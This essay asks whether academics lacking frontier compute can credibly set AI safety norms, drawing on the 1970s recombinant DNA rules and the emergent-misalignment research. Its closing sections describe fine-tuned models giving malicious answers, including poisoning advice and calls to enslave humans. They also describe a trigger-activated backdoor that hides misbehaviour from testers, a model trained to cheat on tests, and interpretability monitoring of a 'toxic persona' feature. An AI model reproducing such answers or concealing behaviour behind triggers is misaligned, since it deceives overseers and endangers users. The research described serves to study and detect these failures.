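# Whether academics without frontier compute can credibly set AI safety norms

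## The access gap and the argument built on it

AI safety norms are rules and standards that aim to reduce the harm AI systems do. A company may adopt them voluntarily, agree to them in a contract or be required to follow them by law. University scientists have written such rules for other technologies. In the 1970s, biologists wrote the safety rules for recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different organisms), and they could make a spliced microbe in the lab to test whether it was dangerous. A university computer scientist who wants to test one of today's most capable AI models for danger usually has to send it questions through a company's service and read the answers. The company holds the model, decides who may use it and for what, and can change it during a study.

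The access gap raises doubt about whether academics, meaning researchers employed by a university or a public research body, can write credible rules for a hazardous technology they have never worked with. The answer depends on what exactly they lack and which parts of rule-making require it.

### What an outsider can see and do

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, a computer works through enormous amounts of data and gradually adjusts the weights to improve the model's outputs. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. The work runs on GPUs, graphics chips that suit this kind of arithmetic. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time, and frontier compute is the computing power needed to train one, which is far more than any university owns.

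Anyone who has a model's weights has white-box access, so they can run the model, alter it, and read its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between a question and an answer. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on a small dataset. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), the machine-learning teacher Jeremy Howard counts these same abilities as the advantage that people inside a company have over users of its restricted service.

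Black-box access lets researchers only send inputs to a model and receive its outputs, normally through a connection called an API, while the company keeps the weights. A researcher can learn a lot this way, for instance by asking the same dangerous question ten thousand times and counting the refusals. But the researcher can't easily tell whether a refusal comes from the model's training or from a separate filter, or what the model would do without the filter. A company may offer an intermediate level of access by letting outsiders fine-tune a model through the API without handing over the weights. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, which gives white-box access to anyone with enough chips to run them.

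The access gap is the difference between what a developer and an outside researcher can see of a model and do with it. It has two sources. One is money, because no university can pay for a frontier training run. The other is permission, because a university with a decent cluster could inspect many models it could never have trained if the developer shared the weights.

### How wide the gap is

Companies now build nearly all notable AI models. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compilation of statistics from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, lists 95 notable models for 2025. Industry built 87 of them (91.6%), industry and academia together built five, other bodies built two, and a university on its own built one. The models come from a list that the research group Epoch AI curates by hand, based on technical advances, historical significance or citations, so the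 count isn't a census. It probably also overstates universities' share of frontier work, because a model can qualify as notable through citations alone. In *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, the computing professors Allen and Taufer (2026) report that industry built nearly 90% of notable models in 2024 and academia built none.

Developers have also been tightening access to their models. Of the 95 models from 2025, they released 45 through an API, the most common form of release, and unrestricted open weights came second. They withheld the training code for 80 and open-sourced it for four. Stanford HAI also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose how many weights several of their most resource-intensive models have, how much data they were trained on or how long training took.

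The figures on academics' own chips are much less reliable. Most come from one survey, reported by Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues in *$100K or 100 Days* (2024). They circulated a questionnaire by word of mouth, Twitter and Slack in April 2024 and got answers from 50 researchers at 35 institutions. About 60% were PhD students. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and the common range was one to eight GPUs for days or, for the better-off, weeks. Most (85%) had no budget for cloud computing, and 10% had access to the H100, then Nvidia's newest data-centre chip. Fifty people recruited this way are weak evidence about academics worldwide, yet Allen and Taufer still relied on the survey in November 2026. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) offers some support, as it found that the median accepted paper on large general-purpose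 models had used four GPUs. The mean was 46, so a few papers used far more.

According to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the magazine Transformer, training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 GPUs. That is 25,000 times the typical academic's four, and the companies also have better chips and run them for longer. Whole universities have more GPUs than single researchers, but still far fewer than the companies. In *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI*, a policy brief from the same Stanford institute, Klyman, Bao and colleagues (2024) point out that Princeton announced a purchase of 300 H100s in the same week that Meta announced 350,000. They conclude that no university in the world can build a frontier system that matches industry's.

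In a survey by Khandelwal and colleagues, between 70% and 80% of respondents used their chips for tasks such as fine-tuning, running existing models and training small ones, and 57% analysed models. Only 17% trained language or vision models from scratch, all with fewer than a billion weights. Apart from training from scratch, this is mostly work on models that somebody else has already trained. For researchers who do this work, whether a company releases a model's weights may matter more than the size of their university's cluster.

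More new AI PhDs are going into academia than in 2022, so the common belief that everyone with talent is leaving for companies is out of date, at least for them. By Stanford HAI's figures for the United States and Canada, 288 went into industry in 2024, about the same as in 2022, and 145 went into academia, up from 79. Industry's share fell from a peak of 77% to 65% over those two years, excluding PhDs who were unemployed, self-employed or in some other position. The figures don't cover established professors, so they can't rule out an exodus of senior researchers.

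The gap between universities is also widening. Allen and Taufer report that among American computing departments that grant PhDs, research spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in the latest year of data, while spending at the 10th and 25th percentiles stayed nearly flat. The academics who can do large AI experiments are increasingly those at a few rich departments.

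### How the gap opened, and a forecast

In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) examined 650 notable models and singled out the quarter that used the most training compute relative to other models of the same period. Academic labs built around 65% of these large models in the early 2010s and around 10% in the early 2020s. Industry-only teams built about 81% of them in 2022. The largest academically led self-supervised model (one that learns from raw data without human labels, as language models do) was ProtT5-XXL, a protein model. Its developers had access to supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory but used less than 1% of the compute used for industry's largest model.

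The paper forecasts from this that academics will do less of the testing and criticism of important models. It argues that companies have commercial reasons to keep models, code and data to themselves, and that outsiders can't test what they can't access, so fewer independent people will examine large models as companies come to build most of them. The evidence for the secrecy comes from 94 papers that presented new models at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. All-academic teams published their code about 81% of the time, and a regression put the rate for all-industry teams about 32 percentage points lower.

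That is a small sample, and the forecast goes well beyond it. Besiroglu and colleagues measured who builds large models and who shares code, and inferred a decline in scrutiny without measuring it. The release figures for 2025 fit the forecast's claim about secrecy. But the same paper also contains evidence that a model no university had trained can attract a good deal of study. After Google released its language model BERT openly in 2018, the number of NeurIPS papers that studied or built on BERT models more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65.

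### The case against academics

Written out as premises, the argument from the access gap goes:

1. A credible norm-setter must be able to study the hazard.
2. The hazard arises only in frontier models.
3. Academics can neither train these models nor inspect them.
4. So academics cannot credibly set the norms.

Academics who can't train or inspect a model can still query it, so the argument relies on an unstated assumption that querying doesn't count as studying the hazard. That assumption seems right for some hazards and plainly wrong for others.

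People hold parts of this argument more often than the whole. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they must join industry to work on state-of-the-art models, and that some feel work without model access is less relevant. He didn't endorse these views. Adam Gleave, the founder of the safety research organisation FAR.AI, said that frontier models take chips, money and engineering staff, and that academic computer science "is not structured to support that". Klyman and colleagues come close to saying that first-hand study is necessary when they write that academia must take a leading role in developing frontier AI if people are to understand it and deploy it safely. But they don't disqualify researchers who lack access, and they want governments to pay for the computers that academia lacks.

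Howard's argument supports both sides. In July 2023 he argued against the white paper *Frontier AI Regulation*, which held that new capabilities are hard to understand without intensive testing and that rules should therefore apply to models before release. Howard agrees that full access brings enormous advantages. He says it leaves the companies better informed than everyone else, including the governments trying to regulate them. This is a problem for the argument against academics, because legislators have no more access to the weights than professors do. Anyone who accepts the first three premises must either disqualify parliaments too or allow norm-setters to rely on tests run by other people, as legislators do when they set crash standards for cars.

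Howard disputes the claim that the hazard arises in the model. A model only calculates numbers, he argues, and can't cause harm until somebody connects it to something and uses it. Rules should therefore govern risky uses, in medicine for example, and people who know hospitals may be better placed to write them than experts on model weights. This works well for harms specific to a setting, but less well for a model that can run code and reach the internet while its developer is still training or testing it, because development and use are then hard to separate. Howard wrote before such systems were common. His argument also leaves out hazards that somebody has to discover in the model before anyone can know which uses are risky.

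Besiroglu and colleagues accept most of the argument's claims about compute but reject its conclusion. They think academics can have the expertise and independence to test large models but need access to them. The paper proposes controlled access to company models, outside audits and public computing.

Access also varies within the companies, and some employees told Transformer that they have little more of it than academics do. Judging credibility by hands-on access would therefore rule out a fair number of people at frontier developers too.

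### The case against the developers

A rival argument is that credible norm-setters must be independent, meaning they must not stand to gain from a weak norm. Developers earn money by releasing models, and a strict norm can delay a release or make it more expensive. On this argument, developers cannot credibly set the norms, however much they know.

Besiroglu and colleagues make the argument in economic terms. Customers don't understand the risks well enough to punish an unsafe product, regulators have trouble writing rules for the same reason, and some of the damage, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, costs the company nothing. As a result, getting to market first pays better than testing slowly. They grant that companies have their own reasons to look for faults, because a developer that understands a model's limits can build a better product. They also grant that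 companies see how a system behaves among real users at scale.

A former OpenAI employee told Transformer anonymously that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for unflattering implications, and that most of their comments concerned appearances rather than rigour. People then avoid projects they don't expect to get cleared. A former researcher there said that claims about how good AI will be face a much lower bar than claims about its downsides. This is anonymous evidence about one company, and someone who has left may have a grievance. Still, a company's interests can affect what it publishes without anyone lying, because inconvenient work is more trouble to publish. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a harsher case, in which one of the Google employees who co-wrote a 2021 paper with Emily Bender on the dangers of large language models reportedly lost their job over it.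 Tenured professors are less likely to lose their jobs this way.

Klyman and colleagues say this could make academia a "more neutral arbiter" in policy debates, if it has the resources. That neutrality is only relative. The brief comes from a university institute and asks for public money for universities, so its authors also have a stake, though a smaller one than a developer's. Academic independence also weakens when academics work with industry. In *Towards Industrial Convergence*, Houssard (2025) compared the papers and code of academic and industrial researchers across some 9,000 publications. Purely academic teams kept distinct practices, while mixed teams leaned towards industry's research questions and ways of working. Mixed teams were also more successful, which gives ambitious academics a reason to join them.

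If both arguments are sound, nobody has both the knowledge and the independence needed to set norms. More likely, the mistake is assuming that one party has to do the entire job.

### Four tasks, and three meanings of "credible"

Setting a safety norm involves four tasks that need different amounts of access. The first is finding the hazard. A fault that shows in a model's answers may need only an API account and patience to find, while a fault in how the model arrives at its answers needs the weights. The second is writing the rule, which requires knowing what the danger is and what developers can feasibly do about it. A writer can learn both from other people's evidence, provided it is honestly reported and reasonably complete. The third is getting the rule adopted, which takes a law, a contract, a condition on funding or enough public embarrassment. Compute can't provide any of these.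 The fourth is checking that developers keep the rule, including as the models change. The argument from access looks strongest for checking, because a rule about what a company does before release may leave no trace that an outsider could find through an API.

The test for each of the eight cases below is who carried out these four tasks and whether they needed a frontier model.

The word "credible" also has three meanings here: a norm-setter can be right, meaning that following the norm reduces harm; people can trust the norm-setter, whether or not the norm is good; and developers can obey the norm-setter, out of conviction or because they have no choice. The access gap mainly affects whether academics are right. Trust has other sources, and academics start with an advantage there. Transformer cites a Pew survey in which the vast majority of American adults were confident that scientists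 act in the public's best interests. The survey asked about scientists in general, so it is only weak evidence about AI professors.

Whether safety norms are obeyed depends on power, so academics who propose them first need powerful people to listen. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* counts 5 witnesses at AI-related hearings of the US Congress in 2017 and 102 in 2025. Industry's share nearly tripled over the period, to 37%, and academia's fell to 15%. But 15% of 102 is about 15 people, three times the total number of witnesses in 2017, so Congress probably hears from more academics than it used to, alongside many more company representatives. These shares don't measure whose advice ended up in a rule.

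## Recombinant DNA: rules written by scientists who could test the hazard

The biologists who wrote the safety rules for recombinant DNA experiments did those experiments themselves. They raised the alarm about their own work and stopped some of it, and two years later the main American funder of medical research was enforcing rules based on their advice. The case is therefore useful for examining how first-hand access to a hazard might make norm-setters credible. The scientists ran the most important safety tests after they wrote the rules, so their credibility at the time can't have come from the results of those tests.

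### The experiment Berg put off

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to splice bacterial genes into SV40, a monkey virus, so that the virus would carry them into animal cells. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters. It had contaminated some lots of polio vaccine in the 1950s, and nobody could be certain it was harmless to people. Berg's graduate student Janet Mertz described the plans at a summer course on Long Island, and Robert Pollack, the microbiologist who taught it, phoned Berg to object. Pollack feared that the virus's genes would end up in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Fredrickson (1991) describes these events in detail in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. He ran the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, when it issued the rules, so he is well informed but not neutral.

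Accounts differ on whether Berg's laboratory meant to put the virus into bacteria. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says Berg hadn't planned to. But according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Mertz had been working since December 1970 on a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy, to carry SV40 genes into a bacterial host. Fredrickson also writes that Berg postponed this step in the autumn of 1971, so the plan was probably real. Berg wrote in a 2008 essay in *Nature* that he had deferred the experiments until he could be sure there was no risk.

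No experiment had shown a hazard. Pollack inferred a possible one from knowing that SV40 can cause tumors in rodents and that *E. coli* lives in the human gut, which took expertise but no new laboratory work.

That same summer Andrew Lewis, a virologist at the NIH, tried to get anyone who received his hybrids of SV40 and a respiratory virus to acknowledge the hazard and take precautions. The hybrids could reproduce on their own, and James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, wanted samples for the laboratory he directed. The NIH later adopted Lewis's idea of a signed memorandum for sharing such viruses, but nobody enforced it, and Fredrickson notes that a number of researchers didn't live up to it. Those researchers worked with the material every day.

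### The letter and the moratorium

In 1972 a new enzyme called EcoRI made splicing much easier. It cuts DNA, leaving "sticky" ends that join to any other DNA cut by the same enzyme. At a conference in June 1973 Herbert Boyer, whose laboratory had isolated the enzyme, described using it to join two plasmids that carried resistance to different antibiotics. The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers, and the Academy turned to Berg.

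Berg and a small committee replied in July 1974 with an open letter, now known as the Berg letter. They asked scientists worldwide to hold off on experiments that would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and on experiments that would link DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other viruses. They also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international conference. According to the letter, as quoted in Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, the pause was to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or had adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading. The second condition proved the more important because it allowed work to resume before anyone knew how large the risk was.

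The moratorium was voluntary. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, say that everyone observed it, although many scientists doubted that the danger was real. Both helped to organise the effort, but the National Library of Medicine gives the same account. Some scientists gave up work already in progress. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum promising to stop experiments he was running.

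### Asilomar, February 1975

The conference took place at Asilomar, on the Californian coast. Berg chose the roughly 150 participants. Most came from universities or public and non-profit institutes, and the list Fredrickson prints includes only about half a dozen people from company laboratories, including those of Merck, General Electric and Searle. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they filed nothing until the conference ended.

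On the second day a panel presented a long and strict scheme for experiments with plasmids. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics of gut infections, asked its members to raise their hands if they had handled organisms that cause epidemics. They admitted that they all had too little such experience. Scientists who could splice genes didn't necessarily know how infections spread. Many had trained as biochemists, and Berg worried that they treated viruses like chemical reagents. So even though the norm-setters worked with the material themselves, they lacked some of the expertise that the rules called for.

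The scientists also had "few data on which to base a scientifically defensible judgment", as Berg (2004) concedes in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. It was hard to see how to get more, because the experiments that would have supplied the answers were the ones that looked most dangerous.

The solution was biological containment, which the Cambridge biologist Sydney Brenner promoted at the conference. Until then the discussion had been mainly about physical containment, such as sealed cabinets and air pressure. Brenner proposed also weakening the organism so that it would die if it got out. This reduced the need to know how harmful a spliced bacterium might be, since one that couldn't survive outside the laboratory was unlikely to do harm. That night, a group of scientists who worked on bacterial viruses designed a safer virus on paper.

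On the third evening a panel of lawyers warned the scientists about negligence suits and suggested that the secretary of labor might gain authority over their experiments. The organisers then spent the night drafting a statement. The next day the participants agreed that work should resume with safeguards and accepted the statement, with only four or five voting against it. Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, was one of them. Another was Boyer's partner Stanley Cohen, who objected to voting on something whose wording he hadn't seen.

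### Matching containment to risk

The NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee met the day after the conference and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. Full guidelines followed in the summer of 1976. They banned some experiments and gave every other kind of experiment two ratings, one for the laboratory and one for the organism.

The laboratory ratings ran from P1 to P4. P1 meant ordinary good practice, as in a hospital microbiology laboratory. P2 added precautions such as safety cabinets for certain operations. At P3, air flowed into the whole laboratory but not out. At P4, scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets, behind airlocks.

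The ratings for the organism ran from EK1 to EK3, named after *E. coli* K-12, a laboratory strain unlikely to settle in the human gut. EK1 required K-12 with approved plasmids or bacterial viruses. For EK2, scientists had to weaken the strain further, for example by making it depend on nutrients scarce in nature or making it sensitive to sunlight and bile acids in the gut. On average, only one bacterium in 100 million was supposed to survive outside the laboratory. EK3 used the same kind of organism, but only after its safety had been confirmed by feeding it to animals.

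P4 laboratories were rare and expensive, but academics could build and test a weakened strain with ordinary microbiology methods. Anyone who then used the strain got the same protection. The NIH wanted survival data before it approved a strain, so this part of the rules was based on measurement from the start.

The scientists could say quite exactly how to contain an organism, but their ratings of how much containment each experiment needed were much closer to guesswork. At Asilomar, one panel put all "shotgun" experiments, which splice random pieces of an animal's or plant's entire DNA into a carrier, in its highest class of hazard. The panel reasoned that mammalian DNA was more likely to contain something that infects people. Fredrickson says it applied its containment levels arbitrarily.

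### What made the rules bind

Academics supplied the expertise behind the guidelines, but the NIH enforced them through funding. They were mandatory for institutions that received NIH funding, and since the NIH paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects, it could punish a laboratory by cutting off support. The other federal agencies that funded such work adopted the guidelines too. Each university also had to have a biosafety committee to oversee its own experiments.

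Companies didn't depend on NIH funding, and the 1976 guidelines contained nothing about them. A committee of federal agencies recommended a national law to cover industry. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA by the end of 1977, but none reached the floor of either house. In January 1980 the NIH added a section on voluntary compliance, which let companies register experiments and have their biosafety committees checked.

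Talbot reports that 51 companies had registered committees by 1983. Several had also asked permission to grow more than 10 litres of modified bacteria at a time, the threshold above which academics needed approval. They wanted to make insulin, growth hormone and interferon. That figure of 51 is hard to interpret without knowing how many companies were doing such work, and registering a committee doesn't prove that a company kept the rules. Talbot was a senior official at the NIH, which had some interest in describing the scheme as a success.

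Some places did make the guidelines compulsory. Talbot lists six towns and cities, including Princeton and Berkeley, along with New York State and Maryland. (The National Library of Medicine says that no federal, state or local controls became law, but Talbot's list is specific and dates from the time, so it's probably right.)

In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, called for a six-month halt to all recombinant DNA work at the P3 and P4 containment levels. It appointed a review board of seven people, among them a nurse, a social worker and a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business. None of them knew anything about recombinant DNA. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions, and the council agreed. The board had no bench access and relied on other people's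 evidence, but it reached a workable decision, though it had the scientists' rules to start from.

### The tests and the relaxation

The strict early rules also slowed the experiments that could show whether the rules were necessary. Work with animal tumour viruses required P4 containment, which hardly any laboratories had. Time's *DOOMSDAY* described "worst case" experiments waiting for a sealed white trailer behind barbed wire on the NIH campus. According to NIAID, the NIH's institute for infectious diseases, the first P4 facility for recombinant DNA research opened at Fort Detrick, Maryland, in 1978.

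The best-known tests used polyoma, a mouse virus that also causes tumours in hamsters. Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and their colleagues at the NIH spliced its DNA into a weakened strain of *E. coli* to see whether a bacterium could deliver a tumour virus to an animal. This was close to what Pollack had feared in 1971. Mice that swallowed or were injected with the live bacteria did not become infected.

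Judging such a result requires knowing what polyoma DNA does without any bacteria. Israel, Chan and colleagues, including Rowe and Martin, measured this in *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* (1979). When injected into mice, the bare DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient at causing infection than whole virus particles, though a thousandth of a microgram or less was still enough to infect a mouse. Animals that ate microgram quantities, around a thousand times as much, didn't become infected.

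The hamster results were less clear-cut. About 10% of newborn hamsters developed tumours after an injection of the DNA. The share rose to 50% when the team first cut the DNA with EcoRI, which is also the first step in splicing it. Yet cutting made the DNA about five times less infectious in mice. Results like these are a good argument for having norm-setters, or somebody they trust, who can run the experiment, because a conference probably wouldn't have predicted both effects.

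The historian Susan Wright accuses the NIH of designing its tests to look reassuring. According to the environmental magazine Grist, scientists at a planning meeting rejected using known pathogens as politically unwise, though scientifically more sensible, and the transcript records one of them calling the matter "molecular politics, not molecular biology". Grist also reports that even the weakened bacteria gave some animals tumours, and that these results never appeared in a major journal.

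The complaint about publication looks overstated, since the team published a paper in Science in September 1979 on tumour tests of cloned polyoma DNA in hamsters. Tumours in some animals also wouldn't show that the bacteria had made polyoma more dangerous, because the bare DNA could cause them too. The complaint about the design is more justified. Using a weakened strain was a fair test of the rules as written, which relied on such strains, but it couldn't show what a hardier gut bacterium would do.

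The NIH had begun to relax the rules before these papers came out. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, experts agreed that *E. coli* K-12 was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA couldn't turn it into a pathogen. One panel's report at Asilomar had included similar calculations, but nobody there had had time to digest them. On 22 December 1978 the NIH issued revised guidelines that lowered the required containment for most experiments and exempted some.

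The revised guidelines also let anyone propose an amendment, which the NIH would publish for comment and the advisory committee would vote on in an open meeting. The rules then changed about every three months, mostly to require less containment, and the NIH set up a programme of risk experiments in 1979 to inform the changes. In 1995, Berg and Singer wrote that most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated and that good high schools taught some of them.

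### What bench access added

The scientists could write the first rules without the polyoma results because they needed to know only what might go wrong, much of which was speculation, and what a laboratory could reasonably do about it. This weakens the premise that a credible norm-setter must first study the hazard, at least for provisional rules that err on the strict side.

Laboratory access mattered more for the detailed rules. A survival limit of one in 100 million is useful only if somebody can make a bacterium that meets it and count the survivors. Access also mattered when the rules turned out to be too strict. Without people who could run risk experiments, or who had handled modified bacteria for years without harm, the NIH would have had little basis for relaxing the rules, and critics would have had little basis for opposing the change. An AI academic could write a cautious first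 rule from published evidence, but would need somebody's test results to know when to loosen it.

Berg thinks the public trusted the scientists mainly because those most involved in the work had called attention to its risks themselves, even though they had every reason to want a free hand. They gave something up by holding back. A professor without frontier compute can't earn trust this way, because the professor has no frontier training run to stop.

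The same fact makes the biologists an odd model for independent academics. They were developing the technology and stood to gain if it went ahead. Berg acknowledges that the participants had a stake in moving the science forward and in not leaving the rules to others. In that respect they resemble researchers inside today's AI companies more than university scientists outside them. Two things helped keep their interest in check: the NIH made the final decision after public hearings, and journalists had watched them argue.

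### Who chose the questions

Sheila Jasanoff, Krishanu Saha and Benjamin Hurlbut think these checks were too weak. In *CRISPR Democracy* (2015), an essay in Issues in Science and Technology on what gene editing should learn from Asilomar, they argue that the scientists narrowed the question to the risks they knew best, such as accidental escape from a laboratory. The conference therefore discussed containment but excluded ethics and biological weapons, and it didn't consider what would happen when companies released modified organisms on purpose. Those subjects resurfaced in decades of conflict over genetically modified crops, with lawsuits, boycotts and wrecked research plots. The essay quotes Senator Edward Kennedy's complaint that the scientists were making public policy "in private".

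Berg had already answered earlier critics on this point. He and Singer wrote in 1995 that the agenda was deliberately narrow, partly because time was short and partly because the other applications were speculative and far off. In 2004 he added that the participants expected society to deal with the other issues as they became imminent. This is a fair defence of a three-and-a-half-day meeting. The 1976 guidelines also barred the deliberate release of modified organisms for the time being, so the NIH was at least aware of the issue.

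It's a weaker defence of letting the same people decide what counted as premature. The criticism doesn't depend on hindsight either. On the third day of Asilomar, participants received an open letter from the group Science for the People. The signatories, who included molecular biologists, wrote that their profession couldn't wisely regulate the work alone and asked for the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. The conference never formally discussed the letter.

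More laboratory access wouldn't have helped scientists anticipate what farmers would do about modified seed, and may have made them more likely to overlook the question, since people who can test one kind of risk are inclined to treat it as the whole problem. Outsiders had more to contribute on that question than on survival rates in *E. coli*.

### Why Berg doubted it would work again

In 2004 people were calling for conferences like Asilomar on stem cells, gene therapy and genetically modified crops. Berg thought such conferences would fail. In the 1970s the scientists themselves had suddenly brought the issue to the public, and they had offered a plan before opposition could become entrenched. Everyone at the conference wanted the research to go on safely, so they had a reason to compromise. The newer disputes involved economic self-interest, as well as religious and ethical beliefs on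 which people wouldn't compromise.

Berg wasn't writing about AI. AI's hazards resemble those of 1975 more than the ethics of embryo research does, because some can be measured and most people on all sides want to avoid an accident. But the economic interests are different. In 1975, biotechnology companies had no products to protect, and the NIH could reach nearly every laboratory through its grants. Companies now build nearly all notable AI models, and no research agency funds enough of that work to make them follow its rules.

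## Emergent misalignment: a hazard found from outside the companies

Unlike the biologists at Asilomar, who could make the organisms they were worried about, the researchers who reported a new AI hazard in February 2025 could neither build nor download the model they studied. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, to write computer code with security holes, and the resulting model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They named the effect emergent misalignment. A model is misaligned when its behaviour goes against human values or its developer's intentions, and "emergent" here means the effect is strong in large models and nearly absent in weak ones.

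The researchers found emergent misalignment partly by accident. In *On Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley says the team had trained the models for an earlier project on whether a model can report a habit it picked up in training. The team also happened to ask the models whether they were aligned with human values, and the models' self-reported alignment was much lower.

### Who found it, and how

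*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), published in Nature, gives a fuller account. None of its nine authors lists an AI company as an affiliation. Five list a university (Warsaw University of Technology, University College London, Toronto, Stanford or Berkeley), and one lists the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. But Betley belongs to Truthful AI, a separate research group in Berkeley, and Niels Warncke to the Center on Long-Term Risk in London. The paper credits the initial finding to Betley and to Anna Sztyber-Betley of the Warsaw university. Academics were central to the team but worked with people from outside universities, so the paper is only partial evidence of what universities can do alone.

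The team trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code, each paired with an answer that contained an unmentioned security vulnerability. After training, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests, as intended. The team then asked it eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another GPT-4o model scored the answers for alignment from 0 to 100. The team discarded incoherent answers and counted any score below 30 as misaligned. By that measure, 20% of the answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. Some answers called for AI to enslave humans. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that when a user said she had had enough of her husband, the model suggested baking him muffins laced with antifreeze.

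In control experiments, models trained on secure code didn't show the effect, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the apparent intent behind the code matters more than the code itself. They also trained a "jailbroken" model to stop refusing harmful requests. It complied with such requests but showed no broad misalignment, while the insecure-code models usually still refused them.

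Training data without code can also produce the effect. The team instructed GPT-4o to be evil and had it continue number sequences, then removed the instruction and fine-tuned a fresh copy on the 14,927 sequences. These often included numbers like 666 and 911. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, mostly when the format of the question resembled the training data. In another experiment, a model misbehaved only when the user's message contained a particular trigger. A tester who didn't know the trigger would probably have judged that model safe.

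Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the 20% figure came from eight questions the team picked after the fact because they drew interesting behaviour. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%, which is still a real effect because the original model's rate was zero.

### What access the finding needed

For GPT-4o, the researchers needed only OpenAI's fine-tuning API. They uploaded a training file and questioned the resulting model without seeing its weights or activations. Betley and colleagues don't say what the experiments cost, but OpenAI subsidised the work with computing credits through its Researcher Access Program. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, supported Betley and the project's supervisor, Owain Evans.

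They used open-weight models to learn what they couldn't through the API. They saved a copy of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a coding model from Alibaba, every ten training steps to see when the bad answers started. They also tested the base version of the model, which Alibaba hadn't yet trained to follow instructions or behave well, to see whether that later training caused the misalignment. The base model became misaligned too, so the later training wasn't the cause.

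The team might have found the effect with open models alone, but it would have been easy to miss. On the standard questions, the Qwen model's rate of misaligned answers stayed well under 10%, and two weaker OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, showed very little misalignment. The effect was obvious only in a stronger commercial model. The team could not train or inspect such a model, but altering it through an API was enough to find the hazard.

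### What OpenAI could see

Four months later, OpenAI published its own study, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) credit Betley's team with the discovery, reproduce it, and get the same effect by training GPT-4o on bad advice about subjects including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. An API customer could have done most of that, but the study's main contribution came from examining the model's internals.

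The OpenAI team used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's activations into "features". Each feature is a direction in the space of possible activations, and it often matches something a person can name. They trained the autoencoder on activations from GPT-4o's base model as it processed some of its original training text, and got about 2.1 million features. Then they measured each feature's average activation before and after fine-tuning and took the 1,000 that had risen most. To test whether a feature caused the behaviour or only accompanied it, they "steered" the model, adding a multiple of the feature's direction to its activations while it answered. Adding the ten features that stood out made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting them made the fine-tuned models behave better.

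The strongest of the ten features responds to speech by morally dubious characters, and Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. OpenAI's summary of the study, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), includes the example of a transcript in which a Nazi airman laughs about his raids. The feature suggests an explanation for emergent misalignment. A model learns to imitate many characters, including villains, from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad code or bad advice strengthens its imitation of a villain, since a villain is likely to produce such answers, and the model also takes on the villain's other traits.

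OpenAI also repeated the experiments on "helpful-only" models, which it had not trained to refuse harmful requests and had not released to the public. These models became misaligned as well. OpenAI then trained o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, by rewarding wrong answers. In its reasoning afterward, o3-mini sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy persona".

By examining the models' internals, Wang and colleagues found warning signs that didn't show up on the ordinary test questions and that an outsider with an API couldn't have seen. When they mixed good and bad training examples in different proportions, misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. But the toxic persona feature was already clearly more active at 5% bad examples, when the models still scored zero for misalignment on the test questions. A model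 trained to cheat on programming tests also scored zero on those questions, but the feature was more active in it than in a comparison model, and it showed more deception on other tests.

This is the best evidence in the episode for the claim that credible testing needs white-box access. As the paper admits, this evidence is limited because the team already knew which misbehaviour to look for, had questions that brought it out, and was comparing models before and after a short training run. The team knew what to look for because people without access to the models' internals had already found the misbehaviour.

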